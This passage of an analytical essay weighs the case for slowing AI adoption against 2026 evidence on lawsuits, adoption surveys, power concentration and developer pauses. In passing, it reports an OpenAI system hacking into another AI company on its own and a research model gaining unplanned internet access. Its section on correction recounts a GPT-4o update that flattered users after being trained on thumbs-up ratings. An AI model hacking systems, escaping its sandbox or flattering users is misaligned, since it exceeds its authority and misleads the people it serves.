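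On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the consumer group's partners as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include developing AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

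Like Estrin, the plaintiffs object to companies that treat their actions "as inevitable". They also share her anger at corporate power. Earlier in 2026, an official at Public Citizen had accused the large companies of releasing dangerous systems, fighting regulation and then asking for help. But the plaintiffs' method is the reverse of hers. A judge's order would bind five developers with or without their consent, and it would not require customers to reconsider using the models already on sale. The plaintiffs also use the executives' own warnings about catastrophe, which had no consequences for the companies when they were made, as evidence against them.

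In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers, so that democracy could catch up with the technology. Environmental groups made a similar demand that month because of the electricity and water the centers use. Like Estrin, Sanders wants more time for policy and dislikes a few rich men deciding for everyone. A shortage of data centers would slow both training and everyday use, which none of the 2023 appeals would have done. It would also slow useful and harmful programs alike, since one that reads X-rays and one that makes fake videos can run in the same building.

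### Doctorow and Clark

The writer Cory Doctorow agrees with Estrin that the dominance of AI is not inevitable, but rejects many of the conclusions usually drawn from that view. "I don't think we need a moratorium on AI," he said in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). He thinks the rush is driven by investors, who value a growing company far more highly than one that has stopped growing. Technology firms that have saturated their markets therefore need to convince investors that they can still grow, and they now do so by claiming that AI can replace workers. Doctorow wants the investment bubble, which he put at $1.4 trillion, to burst soon, because it will do more damage the larger it gets.

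This gives Estrin's "orchestrated frenzy" a motive that her essay mostly leaves out. Doctorow also warns critics that describing AI as an extraordinary technology, even an extraordinarily bad one, helps its makers raise money. This criticism applies only partly to Estrin. Her term "Performative AI" plays down what the systems can do, but she also writes of machines that may change human nature. Doctorow compares AI to a plug-in for a word processor. That comparison looked weaker a month later when, as Swenson recounts, an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own.

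Doctorow also doubts that people can "shop" their way out of monopolies' bad practices, and wants them to organize politically. Estrin's acts of friction are partly decisions about whether to buy something. But a hospital group or a school system has more bargaining power than a single consumer, and she also asks for public policy.

The later appeal most like hers came from David Clark, another builder of the internet and its chief protocol architect from 1981 to 1989. In April 2026 he suggested that "maybe we need to slow things down and think a bit". In *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark* (Woods, 2026), he worries that AI will serve whoever has the power to turn it on, currently the technology giants and successful start-ups, and asks, "So who's on our side?" He also recommends friction. He says computer scientists make everything fast and easy, which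 encourages people to act on instinct when they should stop and reason. His example is an AI agent that watches over a user's shoulder and asks whether they are sure. This is the same personal friction that Estrin discussed in her 2019 article, and he does not extend it to the heads of institutions. Nothing in the interview suggests that he took the idea from her.

Clark is more hopeful than Estrin about the market. He is glad that many of the protocols for AI systems are open, that no single company has won, and that governments began discussing rules much sooner than they did for the internet. He is less satisfied with the internet's early years, which Estrin holds up as a model of shared power. Clark recalls that he and his colleagues expected society to find "all kinds of wonderful things" to do with an open network, and that it found horrible things as well. He now thinks they should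 have given more thought to online identity, national borders, and what happens when anyone in the world can contact anyone else. Involving many organizations in building the internet did not make its designers better at predicting how people would use it.

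## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Estrin and the supporters of rapid release disagree partly about values, such as how much convenience is worth a loss of control. They also make factual claims about how AI spreads, who gains power from it, whether developers correct mistakes in time, and what happens to anyone who slows down. More than three years of evidence now bear on those claims.

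### Is the spread of AI imposed or chosen?

Estrin argues that technology leaders have made people feel they have no choice about AI, while OpenAI and Andreessen assume people adopt it because it helps them.

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Businesses report less use. In a Census Bureau survey cited by Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, the share of firms that said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The figure jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, so some of the apparent growth comes from the change in wording. It has since reached 25.0%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In *Artificial Intelligence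 and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all.

Many people who do use AI say it makes them more productive. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, or about six in ten users against one in ten. Frequent users at work told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). But the gains are very uneven. In a survey across all 50 states (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Time at Work*), 9% of workers said AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Most workers (55%)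 did not use AI regularly.

SurveyMonkey (2026) found that only 6% of workers had an employer that requires AI use and 5% had one that prohibits it. But employers can pressure people to use AI without requiring it, and in SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals reported such pressure.

AI also reaches people who didn't seek it out. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put at the top of results without asking users, a larger share than use chatbots. Respondents in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* complained that companies were forcing AI on them through these summaries and through features built into other products.

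Australia has the best-documented case. Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to its household Office subscriptions there in October 2024. The annual price of a personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, according to Capital Brief's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court for misleading 2.7m Microsoft 365 subscribers*. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft told subscribers to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel, and did not mention that they could keep a plan without Copilot. Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim, according to iTnews' *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*. In November 2025 it apologised for not being clearer and offered refunds to customers who switched back. If the allegation is right, some of the 2.7 million people affected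 paid for AI because they believed they had no alternative, which is almost exactly what Estrin describes.

That evidence concerns a company's conduct, but Estrin inferred manipulation from the feeling of inevitability. Her inference would hold if people were unlikely to feel this way without being manipulated, but competition can produce the same feeling without any deceit. Suppose two accounting firms would both prefer to wait a year before using AI. If each expects the other to start now and undercut its prices, both will start now, and their partners will say they had no choice. In a poll by Talker Research (2026), 46% of 2,000 American adults said AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape. Manipulation and competition would explain that result equally well.

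Public opinion has turned against AI as its use has grown. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans think it is advancing too fast. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level.

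People can consistently find a tool useful and wish everyone would slow down. The accountants are in the same position. This weakens Estrin's diagnosis but helps her remedy, because someone who can decide for a whole organization is better placed to wait than one worried employee. Managers do seem to influence how much workers use AI. Kemp reports in *AI in the Workplace* that where an employer provides AI, 78% of workers who strongly agree that their manager supports it use it frequently, against 44% of the others. The gap is probably partly because managers support AI where it is most useful. Some employees also hold back on their own. Among those who have AI available and never use it, 43% told Gallup that they object on ethical grounds.

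### Does wide release spread power or concentrate it?

OpenAI says that giving everyone access decentralizes power, and Estrin says that large general-purpose systems give a handful of companies too much control.

Access has become cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Open-weight models are also close behind the best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The leading American one, from Amazon, trailed by about six months. Estrin did not foresee this in 2023, and it is the best evidence against her. A company that overcharges or abuses its customers can now lose them to an open-weight model that costs little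 more than the computers it runs on.

But the calculation compares benchmark scores and leaves out models that the leading companies have not released. It also concerns who can use a good model, but very few organizations can build one. Lichtenberg puts AI-related investment by companies worldwide at more than $1 trillion for 2026. Even open-weight models come from well-funded developers who decide what goes into them. Most people have not taken advantage of the choice, either. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Google's Gemini and 17% used Microsoft's Copilot.

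The heads of two leading developers now describe the danger much as Estrin does. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, adds that Amodei and his six cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They would still decide what Anthropic builds after giving the money away.

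Sam Altman of OpenAI said in August that he feared a few companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He blames fear of AI, which he thinks tempts people to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who favours more regulation. Estrin instead blames the ambitions of men in Altman's and Amodei's position, while Amodei attributes the concentration of power partly to luck. Neither executive is neutral, but their admissions carry more weight because people seldom volunteer that they have too much power. The admissions support Estrin's view that power is concentrated, though Amodei's account, if accurate, counts against her view that somebody planned it.

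Estrin uses the early internet as her model of shared power. She includes government among those who shared it but says little about how large its role was. The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and ordered every computer on it to adopt TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. The National Science Foundation chose the same protocols for the national network it funded from the mid-1980s and restricted commercial traffic there for years. Large firms took part under contract, with IBM and the telephone company MCI helping to run the upgraded network from 1988. A 1956 court settlement had kept AT&T, the company best placed to dominate, largely out of the computer business.

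The openness Estrin remembers depended on public money, a government customer that could require a common standard, and a legal restraint on the biggest firm. Very little of it came from buyers refusing to give in. The history supports the policies she hopes for at the end of her essay better than it supports the acts of friction meant to allow time for them.

Open-weight models also make two of Estrin's aims conflict. Relying on them would spread power and leave fewer companies to fear, but it would also make AI harder to slow down, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

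### Does release bring correction in time?

Supporters of gradual release expect developers to find and fix problems while the stakes are low, but Estrin expects a technology to become part of everyday life before anyone fixes its problems.

Both sides can cite an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, as evidence. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 2 May, OpenAI explained the cause in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Developers train such models partly by rewarding the answers they want more of, and OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

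None of OpenAI's tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later.

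OpenAI can say that it found the fault and withdrew the update in under a week. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a launch even when other metrics look good. It also learned that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier and would have been hard to discover in a laboratory. Estrin can reply that some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and that this is what she meant by companies "experimenting on us". A trial with a few thousand volunteers might have caught the fault, especially since some of the company's own testers had already noticed it.

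In this case, the users' approval was part of the fault. Learning from a product's release works when users dislike what harms them, but much less well when they enjoy it, and a company that trusts its ratings will then draw the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI easily undid the bad update after three days, but withdrawing the model itself was harder because, after fifteen months, some people had become attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it restored the model to paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4%, or about ten million people, use them for companionship.

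Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, correction came too late for some users. Lawsuits are also a form of correction, but they depend on harm that has already happened.

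OpenAI released GPT-2 much more gradually, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months in 2019. It has since described this as excessive caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disagrees. He thinks the gradual release already followed the philosophy that OpenAI now recommends. A developer can go slowly and still learn from use, so Estrin disagrees less with OpenAI's principle than with its practice.

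Estrin expects AI to become entrenched mainly because social media did. She calls it "now obvious" that social media led to polarization, but research does not support that certainty. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2017 that polarization in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet least. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, those users spent less time on the platforms but were no less polarized. An experiment that short cannot undo ten years of influence or show what would have happened without the platforms, so social media may still have contributed to polarization.

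A later experiment gives more support to Estrin's worry about entrenchment, though not to what she says about polarization. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Turning it on moved users' views on some political questions in a conservative direction, and turning it off did not move them back, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. This is a small, measured example of an effect that continues after its cause is removed.

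### Can anyone slow down without losing to rivals?

Andreessen argues that if a country or company slows down, somebody else will take the lead. Estrin believes leaders can slow the frenzy if they choose to.

Two developers paused training or withdrew models in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July after 19 days. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a model quickly. In December, both companies still made some of the strongest public models.

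These interruptions were short, so they show only that a leading company can survive a pause of a few weeks. Raschka's estimate gives a rough idea of how much of its lead a company would lose in a longer one. If the best open-weight developers are three months behind, a 12-day halt uses up about an eighth of the lead, and a six-month pause like the one the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 would last twice as long as the lead itself. This assumes the followers would keep their pace with nobody ahead to imitate, which they might not.

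The Anthropic case also shows that a government can take a model away from its customers almost overnight, despite claims that AI's rollout is inevitable. Estrin would find little comfort in the method, because a few officials made the decision and she had asked for power to be spread more widely. An analysis in Lawfare described the government's arrangements as a licensing system in practice, though the executive order behind them disclaims any licensing requirement.

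Estrin was asking customers to wait, which carries a different risk from a developer stopping training. New York City's public schools restricted ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 over worries about cheating and accuracy, though pupils could still use it at home. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the policy and wrote that fear had made the city overlook what the technology could do for teachers and pupils. The city had not decided what it wanted to find out or obtain during the delay, and after four months it had gained little from waiting.

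Italy did better. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more about its use of personal data, given Europeans a way to object to their data being used in training, and added an age check. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found increased use of tools for getting round the block. A single regulator with specific demands and the power to enforce them had won some concessions in four weeks, with modest disruption, though a good deal of use continued despite the block.

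Most delay since then has been unplanned. Altman, whose company started the rush, admitted in August 2026 that he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4. But businesses needed time to change their software, budgets, compliance procedures and people's responsibilities. SiliconANGLE reports that he now thinks this is good because it will make the transition "smoother and slower". The White House, by contrast, treats slow adoption as a bottleneck.

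Estrin wanted to give people time to make policy. Many employers still seem to have none. In August 2026 only 26% of US employees told Gallup that their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI, and SurveyMonkey found that 55% of workers had an employer with no official AI policy.
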